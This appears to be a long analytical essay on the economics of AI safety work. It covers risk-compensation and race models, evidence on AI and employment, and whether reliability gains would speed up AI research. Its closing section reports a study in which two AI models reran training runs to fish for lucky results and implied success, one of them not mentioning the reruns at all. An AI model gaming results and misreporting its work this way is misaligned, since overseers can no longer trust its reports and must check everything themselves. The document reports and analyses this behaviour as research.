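If k is positive, k/S shrinks as S grows, so survival becomes less likely as people do more safety work. The table shows what happens when k = 2.

| Safety work, S | Developer's choice, C | Survival | Survival if C stays at 2 | Survival if C can't exceed 3 |
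|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Doubling S from 4 to 8 would raise survival from 0.61 to 0.78 if the developer changed nothing. Instead, the developer triples C from 2 to 6, and survival falls to 0.47. The developer's expected payoff is highest when the proportional gain from a little more capability, 1/(C + k), equals the proportional loss of survival, 1/S. This means C + k must equal S, so when S doubles and k stays at 2, C has to triple. The developer's expected payoff rises from 2.4 to 3.8, but anyone who cares only about survival is worse off.

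If k = 0, the developer considers life without AI no better than a catastrophe. It sets C equal to S, and the probability of survival is exp(−1), or 0.37, however much safety work people do. A start-up that will go bankrupt without its product may be close to this position, since it loses everything either way. If k is negative, the developer considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe, and safety work raises the probability of survival. With k = −2, doubling S from 4 to 8 raises it from 0.22 to 0.29. So safety work makes survival more likely only for the most reckless developers, and even then survival stays unlikely.

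The last column of the table is more realistic, because there is usually a limit to what a developer can gain by taking more risk. Survival falls until C reaches the limit, then rises with further safety work. Trammell thinks aviation followed this path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

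These results depend partly on the formula for survival. If survival is S/(C + S) instead, the developer does nothing while S is below k and goes straight to the limit as soon as S passes k. With k = 2 and a limit of 3, survival still dips, but it drops suddenly from 1 to 0.4 at that point, and all later safety work raises it. Nobody has measured the survival curve for AI, so the model can show that safety work could backfire but not how likely that is.

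A developer may also misjudge the danger. In the original model with S = 4 and k = 2, a developer who believes that S is 8 will choose C = 6, and survival will be 0.22 instead of 0.61. Showing developers how dangerous their systems are can therefore raise survival even if the technology stays the same. Trammell gives this as a reason to favour tests of dangerous capabilities. In his model, people should also prefer safety work that protects the moderately capable systems a company would deploy anyway, because such work does less to make riskier systems attractive.

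### How much restraint is there to lose?

Critics of the model point out that a developer can only offset safety work by taking more risk if fear of an accident was holding it back. If companies already release the most capable systems they can build, making those systems safer is simply good. Trammell largely accepts this about the present. He expects it to change if future systems offer enormous benefits and carry large risks, because developers would then have good reason to hold back but also a lot to gain from going ahead.

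Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon backed the idea. If companies did slow down for that reason, progress in safety would give them a reason to speed up again, as they would presumably intend.

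Companies that use AI already restrict their agents considerably, for example with the step limits and read-only access that Pan and colleagues found. These companies could get far more out of their agents if errors didn't matter, so Trammell's model suggests stronger risk compensation in ordinary office work than in the labs that build the models. Errors in office work are also far smaller, and a company that gives an agent too much freedom can usually take some of it back.

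### When safety gains are competed away

Competition gives developers another reason to use a safety gain to increase performance. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) let users explore this in an interactive model, *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with them, describes a curve showing the highest performance a developer can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough moves the curve so that a system with the same performance is safer. But each developer can also choose a riskier system than before to beat its rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit.

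A much simpler contest than theirs shows how the benefit can disappear. Two developers choose C₁ and C₂. The first wins with probability C₁/(C₁ + C₂), the chance of survival is exp(−(C₁ + C₂)/S), and only a winner who survives gets anything. The first developer's best choice satisfies

1/C₁ − 1/(C₁ + C₂) = 1/S.

The left side is the proportional gain in the chance of winning, and the right side is the proportional loss in the chance of survival. If the developers are identical, each chooses S/2, for a total of S. The chance of survival is then exp(−1), or about 0.37, however much safety work anyone does. Without a rival, a developer would win with even the smallest C and could keep the risk close to zero.

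Now suppose that neither developer can go beyond C = 3. Survival stays at 0.37 until S reaches 6, then rises to 0.47 at S = 8 and 0.61 at S = 12. The tradeoff model of Trager and colleagues has the same pattern. Small advances in safety may achieve nothing until developers reach the limit of performance, when further advances begin to reduce risk.

Modeling Cooperation concludes, oddly, that safety research may help most when companies care least about safety, because those companies are already at the limit of performance. But it adds that an advance in safety might lead researchers to push that limit outwards, and companies would then offset some of the safety gain by taking more risk. It also considers a rise in total risk highly unlikely in practice, though Trammell's model produces one easily. In the tradeoff model, total risk rises only under two restrictive assumptions, one of which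 is that the safety method works equally well at every level of performance. A method that works only for less capable systems reduces risk, because it doesn't help developers with more dangerous ones.

How much performance a developer can buy by giving up safety depends on the fault. In a related model, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, write the odds of avoiding a disaster as

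s = A Xₛ^α p^(−θ),

where Xₛ is the computing power spent on safety, p is the system's performance, and A and α describe how productive safety spending is. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Performance grows with the computing power spent on it, raised to the power β. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, the odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 2, four times as much computing power halves those odds. With θ = 0.5, it raises them by 41%.

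Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ could be low or even negative where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars. The same may be true of factual errors in accounting software. But a developer can give up safety without losing sales when customers can't see the faults.

Jensen and colleagues also point out that a carmaker can raise performance by letting its cars drive themselves on city streets as well as highways. Better software could therefore make highway trips safer, or let the carmaker put its cars into harder traffic with the same crash rate as before. Letting an agent send payments that it could previously only draft is a similar case.

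### Races with a shared risk of disaster

More recent models describe the race over time. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Racing to Ruin*, two firms keep developing until they decide to stop for good. Each step raises a firm's profits but might cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, for some simple kinds of competition the leading firm stops when the proportional gain in profit from another step equals the risk of taking it.

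Suppose profits grow by a factor of e for each unit of development, and the hazard per unit at level t is ht. Firms then stop developing at t = 1/h, by which point the accumulated hazard is ht²/2 = 1/(2h). With h = 2, they stop at t = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 22%. If researchers halve the hazard at every level, so that h = 1, the firms continue to t = 1 and the chance rises to 39%. A single firm with the same profits would stop at the same point, so the result doesn't depend on competition.

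In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists distinguish two kinds of progress in safety. In their model, a safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, on a scale where a firm's maximum speed of development is 1. There is no risk while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. When it is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, λ, which is constant in the simplest version of the model. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

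If both firms keep pace with the threshold, their profits grow at rate g(α − β). If both race, profits grow at α − β, faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but the firms face the hazard. They can therefore keep pace permanently only if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). A race sustains itself as long as λ is no more than (1 − g)α. The cases below use α = 2 and β = 1.

| Speed of the safety threshold, g | Hazard above it, λ | What the firms can sustain |
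|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | Pacing |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Either |

Cutting the hazard from 1.2 to 0.3 makes firms less afraid to cross the threshold and turns a safe situation into a race. If time is measured in years, a race at the lower hazard has a 78% chance of ending in disaster within five years. Raising the threshold's speed from 0.5 to 0.8 makes pacing possible again, because firms give up less growth by staying safe. A method that limits the damage from an untrustworthy system might lower the hazard, and one that lets people trust more capable systems might speed up the threshold, although many real methods would do some of both. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest models for longer, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

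All of this assumes that firms know the hazard and respond to it rationally. A calibrated model gives a less gloomy result. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulates three laboratories racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power goes to research, the transition would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. If they still raced but each had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of the usual 5%, the chance would be 53.6%. In this model, safety work keeps much of its benefit even when laboratories race, but it reduces the risk far less than slowing down does. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan presents it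 as an illustration rather than an estimate.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead, and once both members of a pair had chosen it, they tended to keep choosing it. If companies behave similarly, the safety gained from a new method is more likely to be lost to faster development when companies that are behind can use the method to speed up than when it helps only the leader.

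### The ditch of danger

David Krueger's "ditch of danger" requires only a developer who bears a small part of the harm, even if there is no race and people use the system as they did before. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he gives the example of a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With about 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 8,000 deaths, or $125,000 of profit per expected death. US regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so they would reject the trade. The owner might accept it, because their own chance of dying is only one in a million.

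Let q be the probability of a disaster, B the benefit of deployment, D the developer's own loss in a disaster and W the whole world's loss. If the developer collects all of B, it deploys when qD < B, but deployment is good for the world only when qW < B. The ditch is the range of q between B/W and B/D, where the developer deploys even though deployment is bad for the world. If B is $1 billion, D is $10 billion and W is $1 trillion, this range runs from 0.1% to 10%.

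Research that cuts the risk from 12% to 8% leads the developer to deploy the system, which brings the world $1 billion of benefit and $80 billion of expected loss. Research that then cuts the risk from 8% to 1% reduces the expected loss by $70 billion. So safety research does harm only when it leads a developer to deploy a system too early, and it is valuable when people already use the system. Many AI products are already in wide use, which weakens the argument against improving them. The argument is stronger for uses that companies still consider too risky, such as letting agents run critical infrastructure unsupervised.

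Krueger adds that a safer design may still leave people unsure whether the system is safe. He therefore dislikes the term "alignment tax", which suggests that a company can pay the tax and then have an aligned system. Claims of a negative alignment tax, like OpenAI's for process supervision, often leave out the cost of checking whether the system is safe. One way to check is to keep a person in the loop, but he expects this to become extremely expensive, since an AI could act in milliseconds while an organisation might take weeks to discuss a result and decide.

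Nathan Barnard, who has written about how safety research could do harm, says the ditch would be most dangerous if alignment were very hard, the people in charge did not know this, and safety were all or nothing, so that a partial solution gave little protection. Fixing the faults of weaker systems would then make them profitable and reassuring without making a much more capable successor any safer.

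Whether such research does more harm than good depends on how likely deployment is and how likely disaster is after deployment. Suppose research doubles the probability of deployment from 20% to 40%. If the problem is hard and research lowers the probability of disaster after deployment only from 50% to 45%, the overall risk rises from 10% to 18%. If the problem is easier and that probability falls to 10%, the overall risk drops to 4%. Barnard thinks safety research looks better if failures are gradual, because each improvement then reduces the harm. He also favours continuing the research while its value is uncertain, because stopping a research programme is easier than starting one.

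### Data that could tell the models apart

For ordinary deployment, the most useful figure would be each system's error rate at the time its owner stopped checking its work, collected for the same task over several years. As systems improve, this rate should stay about the same if Critch is right and fall if Christiano is right. Utah could collect such figures cheaply, and the thresholds in its future agreements would also be evidence.

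A firm that tracked only error rates would miss risk compensation, which shows up in what people ask a system to do. It would also have to record how many tasks it leaves unchecked, what permissions the system has and how much harm each uncaught error does. Suppose the error rate halves and the number of unchecked tasks rises by 60%. If the average harm per error stays the same, total harm falls by only 20% (0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8), so wider use has cancelled three fifths of the improvement. If the number of unchecked tasks more than doubles, total harm rises. The extra tasks also have benefits, so a rise in total harm doesn't prove that the improvement was a mistake.

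To establish cause and effect, a supplier could give an improvement to randomly chosen customers first and follow both groups. The trial would have to be long, because Claude Code users came to rely more on automatic approval only over hundreds of sessions, and a month's trial could miss most of the change in behaviour. Laboratories could also record which models they held back over safety concerns, and whether they released them once new safeguards arrived. These records would show whether safety concerns had been holding back releases that safety research could then allow.

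Cars have provided the most evidence on risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely cancelled the benefits of new safety features by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little compensation or none. According to Modeling Cooperation, compensation usually reduces the benefits of seat belts and bicycle helmets without eliminating them. Trammell notes that drivers need time to learn that their cars are safer, and that the resulting slow changes in behavior are easy to miss.

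US road deaths per mile have fallen by more than three quarters since 1966, but total deaths have fallen by only about a quarter because Americans now drive about three and a half times as far. People drive more for many reasons, such as higher incomes and the growth of suburbs, so these figures don't measure risk compensation. But a study that counted only deaths per mile would miss any increase in driving that safer cars caused.

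Studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, have found especially strong compensation. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, which is a bigger reward than the few minutes a commuter saves by driving more recklessly. This fits the models, in which compensation is strongest when people are holding back a lot and have much to gain from taking more risk. Companies racing to build the most capable AI are probably more like racing drivers than commuters. A firm that uses AI to process invoices gains less from each extra risk, so a reasonable first guess is that it would compensate only partially, as drivers do with seat belts.

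Even that guess may be too optimistic, because drivers can be hurt in their own crashes, whereas a firm can often leave its customers to bear the consequences of an AI's errors. Drivers also learn about a crash immediately, while a wrongly denied insurance claim may go unnoticed for months. But a firm can keep better records than a driver and can restore human review within a day if errors rise.

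## Does better reliability displace workers?

If an insurer lets an AI agent approve routine claims without review, the clerk who used to check them loses a task. Whether the clerk also loses the job depends on what other work the job involves and how many claims the insurer now handles. A clerk who keeps the job may still lose bargaining power, because the insurer could manage without them and has less reason to offer a raise.

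These losses may also take a long time to arrive. The automatic telephone switchboard dates from the 1880s, but the number of American operators did not peak until the 1930s, at about 180,000. The last manual boards stayed in use for roughly another half-century, according to AEI, a think tank.

### Ten steps in a row

Errors accumulate over the steps of a claim, as they do for the agents discussed earlier. A ten-step claim succeeds 90% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 99% of the time if each is 99.9% reliable. Improving each step's reliability by less than one percentage point therefore cuts failures from 96 to 10 per thousand claims.

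The effect on the reviewer depends on whether the insurer keeps review. If a reviewer checks every finished claim and sends failures back for another attempt, the average ten-step claim needs 1.11 checks at 99% reliability per step and 1.01 at 99.9%, so the improvement saves only 9% of the reviewer's time. But the firm in the opening section's example drops review once the error rate falls below 1%. At 99.9% per step the error rate is just under that threshold, so the same improvement saves all of the reviewer's time.

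### The worker who keeps the last task

In the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of production, one badly done task can ruin everything else. He named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the theory to jobs that AI can partly do in *O-Ring Automation*, and Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* goes through their model step by step.

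A worker has h hours to divide among n tasks. Spending x hours on a task produces quality ax, where a is the worker's productivity. Output is the product of all the qualities, so a worker who divides the time equally produces

(ah/n)ⁿ.

The firm can rent a machine that does any one task at quality θ. If it automates k tasks, the worker has more time for each of the others, and output becomes

θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

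Comparing the two expressions shows that automation raises output if

θ/(ah/n) > ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k).

The left side is the machine's quality relative to the worker's old quality. In a job with four tasks, automating one of them raises output if the machine is more than 42% as good as the worker was. Even a mediocre machine can help, because the worker puts the freed hours into the other three tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

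Suppose the worker has 40 hours and achieves quality 1 on each of four tasks. Each machine costs 1.5 units of output. The table shows the output left after paying for the machines but before paying the worker.

| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Net output, machine quality 0.95 | Net output, machine quality 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
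| 2 | 20 | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 40 | −1.07 | 0.13 |

When machine quality rises slightly, from 0.95 to 1.05, the firm goes from automating nothing to automating two tasks at once, which is half of the job. Automating only one task at 1.05 would lose money, but because the qualities multiply, each machine makes the next one more valuable.

The worker may now earn more, since the firm's output depends heavily on the two tasks that are left. The last task is the hardest to automate, even if it was no harder than the others at the start, because a machine has to compete with a worker who spends all 40 hours on it and achieves quality 4. But a machine that does the last task well enough saves the firm the whole wage. A reader of Imas's essay concluded that such workers become increasingly valuable until they are no longer needed.

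The focus mechanism is weaker when quality means the chance of getting a step right, because that chance can't exceed 1. A clerk who is already right 98% of the time gains little from spending twice as long on each claim, so the insurer would rather have the clerk handle more claims, or employ fewer clerks. The model suits work that keeps improving with time. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and can spend longer on a client's strategy.

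### When productive workers lose their jobs

Higher output per worker can lead a firm to hire or to fire, depending on its customers. Suppose productivity rises by a factor of g and prices fall in proportion. If ε is the elasticity of demand (the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%), sales grow by a factor of g^ε and the number of workers changes by a factor of

g^(ε − 1).

If productivity doubles, the firm needs 29% fewer workers when ε is 0.5 and 41% more when ε is 1.5. Invoice review is probably closer to the first case, because cheaper checking doesn't make a company receive many more invoices.

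The number of tasks in the job matters too. Imas gives an example in which automating a task costs $10 million. If the worker is still needed for 19 other tasks, the firm pays the $10 million and still pays the wage. If it is the only task left, the firm can save the wage. This is why Imas worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants. Consultants rank higher on the usual measures of "exposure" to AI, which count the share of a job's tasks that AI could help with. Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that such measures overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other.

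Working hours don't fall in proportion to the share of cases that AI handles, either. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), on automating the review of company projects, warns that the exceptions left to people may cost more than the average case. If an agent handles 90% of claims but the other 10% used to take up 40% of the clerks' time, the insurer saves at most 60% of the hours. It may then use those hours to process more claims instead of laying anyone off.

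### Merging chains of AI steps

Reviewers check stages of a longer process, and making one stage reliable can remove the need to check another. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm with a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step, let AI do it and check the result, or let AI run several steps in a row (a "chain") and check only the last step's result.

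If the check takes t minutes and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, a person expects to spend

t/(q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

minutes on the chain, because AI starts again after each failure. A longer chain fails more often but still needs only one check per attempt.

This can lead a firm to give AI a step that people do better. In one of the paper's examples, a person would need 25, 6 and 8 units of time for three steps, and AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the firm considers each step separately, the person does the first two and checks AI's work on the third, for a total of 35.4 units. If AI attempts all three, about three attempts in four fail, but each check takes 4 units, so the total human time falls to 15.6 units.

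In another illustrative example, AI succeeds 99% of the time at each step of a ten-step process except step five, which it does poorly. A person does step five in 5 minutes and spends 20 minutes on each of two checks, one after step four and one after step ten. Including repeats, this takes 47 minutes per case. If AI becomes 99% reliable at step five, it can do all ten steps with a single check at the end. The person then spends 22 minutes per case, including repeats, which saves 25 minutes even though step five took only 5.

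In this example the firm should merge the chains as soon as AI succeeds at step five 47% of the time. At that point both arrangements take 47 minutes of human work, so the sudden reorganisation doesn't cause a sudden drop in the number of people needed. Human hours fall afterwards, as AI gets better at step five. Demirer and colleagues find similar thresholds in a two-step example, where AI quality ranges from 0 to 1. Below 0.5 the firm uses no AI, from 0.5 to about 0.92 it uses AI for the easier step and checks the result, and above that it chains both steps.

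*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) predicts sudden layoffs instead. In its model, a firm replaces a worker once AI costs less after adjusting for risk, so the firm can stop paying a whole salary as soon as AI crosses that threshold. Demirer and colleagues count only human time as a cost, which rules out such a jump. Their result looks more realistic where people still check the output, while sudden layoffs look more realistic where AI takes over a whole role.

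Demirer and colleagues also assume that the reviewer checking the chain notices every failure. If the reviewer misses some, long chains become riskier, and an error in step two may be hard to recognise by step ten. A firm might then keep the intermediate check even after fixing step five.

In this model, workers lose tasks and some lose their jobs, but the role of final checker survives because someone always checks the end of a chain. That role may pay less, because the checker needs only the skill to judge the final output. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a job-protection rule requiring certain tasks to stay together in one job can preserve a senior role while eliminating the junior role that used to do the automated task.

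### Do AI tasks cluster?

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues took about 18,000 tasks from a US database of occupations and combined them with ratings of what AI could do and records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for. The database doesn't give the order of tasks, so they had a language model put them in order. They also used 525 groups of business activities whose order practitioners had documented.

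Within an occupation, the tasks that AI performed tended to be next to each other. They formed runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than in randomly shuffled data. AI was also 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it did the one immediately before or after, even among similar occupations or similar kinds of task. That is a sizeable difference, because AI performed only about 13% of tasks overall.

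The model also predicts that firms use AI less when the steps it could do are scattered. The documented business processes fit this prediction, but the occupations showed no clear effect, although Demirer and colleagues had reported one in a February version of their paper. They describe all these results as associations, not causal effects.

The results are stronger evidence of clustering than of the removal of human checks, because the usage records don't show whether a person checked the work between neighbouring tasks. Runs also averaged only 1.45 tasks, which means over half were a single task, so long unchecked chains were rare in these data.

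### Weak links in the whole economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They call tasks "weak links" when a large output of one can't make up for a small output of another, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. If this elasticity is 0.5 and all tasks count equally, total output is the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs. In that case, if machines made the output of nine tenths of all tasks unlimited while the rest stayed the same, total output would rise at most tenfold.

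Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to US data on past automation and used it to simulate future growth. Growth speeds up slowly in the simulation, with output only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, and 19% higher in 2060. They call the numbers very preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry's work was already automated. A model fitted to data on earlier technologies, such as tractors and spreadsheets, may also miss a more abrupt change caused by AI.

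In this model, automation can follow three paths. If machines eventually do every task, labour's share of income falls to zero. If people keep a small set of tasks forever, labour's share rises towards 100%, because everything machines make becomes so cheap that nearly all spending goes on what people still do. On the third path, the shares stay constant. Output per person is almost the same on all three paths for the next 75 years, so automating the last few tasks affects labour's share of income far more than it affects output this century.

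Fortune (2026) reported a Yale economist's argument that average wages could be higher after AI can do all work, even though labour's share of income would shrink because output would grow faster than wages.

| Model | While one step is still unreliable | Once AI does that step well |
|---|---|---|
| Gans and Goldfarb, one job | The worker concentrates on it, and pay may rise | The firm can do without the worker |
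| Demirer and colleagues, one process | A person does it, and another check comes before it | The chains merge and one final check remains |
| Jones and Tonetti, the economy | It limits output and can support labour's share | Growth can accelerate, and labour's share falls to zero if no other task needs people |

### Call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for displacement, because much of the work is short conversations that AI can already handle. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), call centre employment worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell from a year earlier in only the latest eight of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

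The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centres used to grow in step with other office work, but since the launch of ChatGPT they have stalled or shrunk while other office work has kept growing. This makes a general slowdown an unlikely explanation, though companies could have cut back after overhiring during the pandemic.

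Half of the workers who move on in those countries take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% move into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay rises by 7 to 13%. Workers can therefore lose a lot of income even if they find another job quickly.

In the Philippines, by contrast, call centre employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. This is compatible with the global decline, because most of that period came before the peak of December 2023 and one country can gain jobs that others lose.

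AI may have helped move call-centre work to the Philippines. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of an obstacle. The same article describes a different view, that AI's weaknesses will keep call centres in business. If those weaknesses are the main reason call-centre work has grown there, making AI more reliable would threaten those jobs. If Harrington is right, better AI could keep moving jobs to the Philippines, at least until it can handle the calls itself.

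### Fewer jobs for beginners

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations stayed stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI tends to do the work itself rather than assist a person.

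The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* puts the gap at about 19%, according to Quasa's *AI’s 19% Entry-Level Employment Gap, Explained* (2026). The gap is measured relative to less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. If employment in less exposed occupations grew from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would put exposed occupations at about 89. The revised analysis finds no widespread displacement across the economy and treats the pattern as descriptive.

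*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a Danish study, comes closer to identifying AI as the cause because it uses data on which firms adopted AI. It followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each with its earlier employment trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further below trend than at other firms. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which shrank by hiring less rather than by laying people off. In occupations exposed to AI, employment was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in others.

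Firms choose when to adopt AI, so some may have adopted it because they already planned to hire fewer people. The effect was too small to show up in total Danish employment. Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of the fall in employment in AI-exposed industries to AI adoption.

Surveys of workers can miss slower hiring. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had received a promotion related to it (SmarterArticles, *AI and the Jobs Never Posted*, 2026). Such a survey can't count people whom a company would otherwise have hired, because they don't know about the job they didn't get. Irwin and Brown, in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), also suggest that AI may be slowing hiring rather than raising unemployment.

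Yet it isn't clear so far that fewer openings have made it harder for graduates to find work, as they eventually should. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed didn't change the result. Young people may be finding work in less exposed occupations, which would produce a large gap in the ADP data but little change in unemployment.

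### Losing bargaining power

AI can reduce pay without replacing anyone. Suppose losing a clerk would cost an insurer $90,000 a year, and the clerk could earn $50,000 elsewhere. If they split the difference, the clerk earns $70,000. Now suppose an AI agent could do the work for $65,000, including the cost of its errors. The insurer will then pay the clerk at most $65,000, so splitting the difference gives the clerk $57,500. If the agent starts making fewer errors and its full cost drops to $55,000, the clerk's pay falls to $52,500. The insurer doesn't have to deploy the agent for this to happen, but its threat to do so must be believable.

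The evidence on pay is mixed. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 and found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth where people use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, conclude that companies are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages. But the decline was largest for the lowest earners, at 10.7%, and not significant for top earners. Low-paid Americans had received unusually fast raises after the pandemic, and the end of those raises could explain part of the result.

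The payroll studies found the opposite pattern. Wages at the Danish adopters didn't respond, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms adjusted mainly through employment. This may be because firms find it easier to leave a job unfilled than to cut current employees' pay. Lower bargaining power would then reduce pay slowly, as inflation erodes wages and new employees accept worse offers.

Pay and employment can also move in opposite directions for a long time. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two clerical occupations after computers took over routine parts of both. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their numbers grew by 175%. Total pay therefore fell by about 5% for accounting clerks and more than doubled for inventory clerks.

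Labour's share of income reflects all these changes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at about 54% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2025, then the lowest since 1947. It had been above 60% in 2000, and most of the fall came before ChatGPT was released. Globalisation, the growing power of large firms and older kinds of automation probably contributed, so the decline isn't a measure of AI's effect.

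### Reliability or capability?

None of these employment studies separates the effect of more reliable AI from that of more capable AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues come closest, by comparing occupations where AI does the work with those where it assists. But AI may take over a task because it makes fewer mistakes or because it has learned to do something new, and models improved in both ways during the study period. The 11% gap at Danish firms likewise reflects everything that AI adoption changed, including speed and price.

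Official approvals could be a better test. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* predicts that firms will replace workers when a regulator certifies a system, because certification lowers the expected cost of errors even if the system stays the same. Researchers could compare hiring before and after such an approval, at firms that use the system and similar firms that don't. A fall in hiring would show how much doubts about reliability had limited the replacement of workers, but it would also reflect any change in legal liability that came with the approval. The best cases would therefore be those where the law stayed the same and only the evidence about errors changed.

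## Would the same fixes speed up AI research?

AI researchers are among the people who check AI's work. An AI company that stops reviewing its research agents may get better agents sooner, and those agents can take over more of the next round of research, whereas an insurer that stops reviewing its claims agent gets cheaper claims processing. A method that makes AI trustworthy enough to do research without review could therefore shorten timelines more than one that makes it trustworthy enough to process insurance claims.

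Anthropic has described an extreme case in which AI builds its own successors and only computing power limits the pace. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the company is "least certain" whether anyone can solve alignment there, because rare faults could become more frequent and less understood until people lose control. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that companies also have a strong incentive to remove people from AI research, since the first to automate its research could gain a decisive advantage.

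### Fifteen per cent of a human result

Owen and Bye (2026), who write for the research group Epoch AI, tested whether AI could make a discovery from start to finish. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training method, giving each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. They compared the results with a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published that method, and neither AI model had seen it.

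On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time the figure drops to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models nevertheless implied that they had succeeded. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points too high, even if the method has no effect. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence, but whatever the cause, they had to check every result themselves.

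A short calculation shows how much honest reports would be worth. Suppose each attempt costs a, checking it costs c, and a share p of attempts succeed. If only successful agents claim success, each real discovery costs

a/p + c.

If every agent claims success, people have to check every attempt, and each discovery costs

(a + c)/p.

The table assumes, for illustration, that an attempt costs $5,000 and an expert's check costs $10,000.

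| Share of attempts that succeed | Cost per discovery, honest reports | Cost per discovery, every agent claims success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $510,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 10% | $60,000 | $150,000 |
| 50% | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| 90% | $15,556 | $16,667 |

Making the agents honest can cut the cost by at most two thirds here. Raising the success rate from 1% to 10% cuts it by nine tenths, even if the agents keep exaggerating. Honesty would matter more if attempts cost little compared with expert time, and less if each attempt used a lot of computing power, as experiments on the largest models do.

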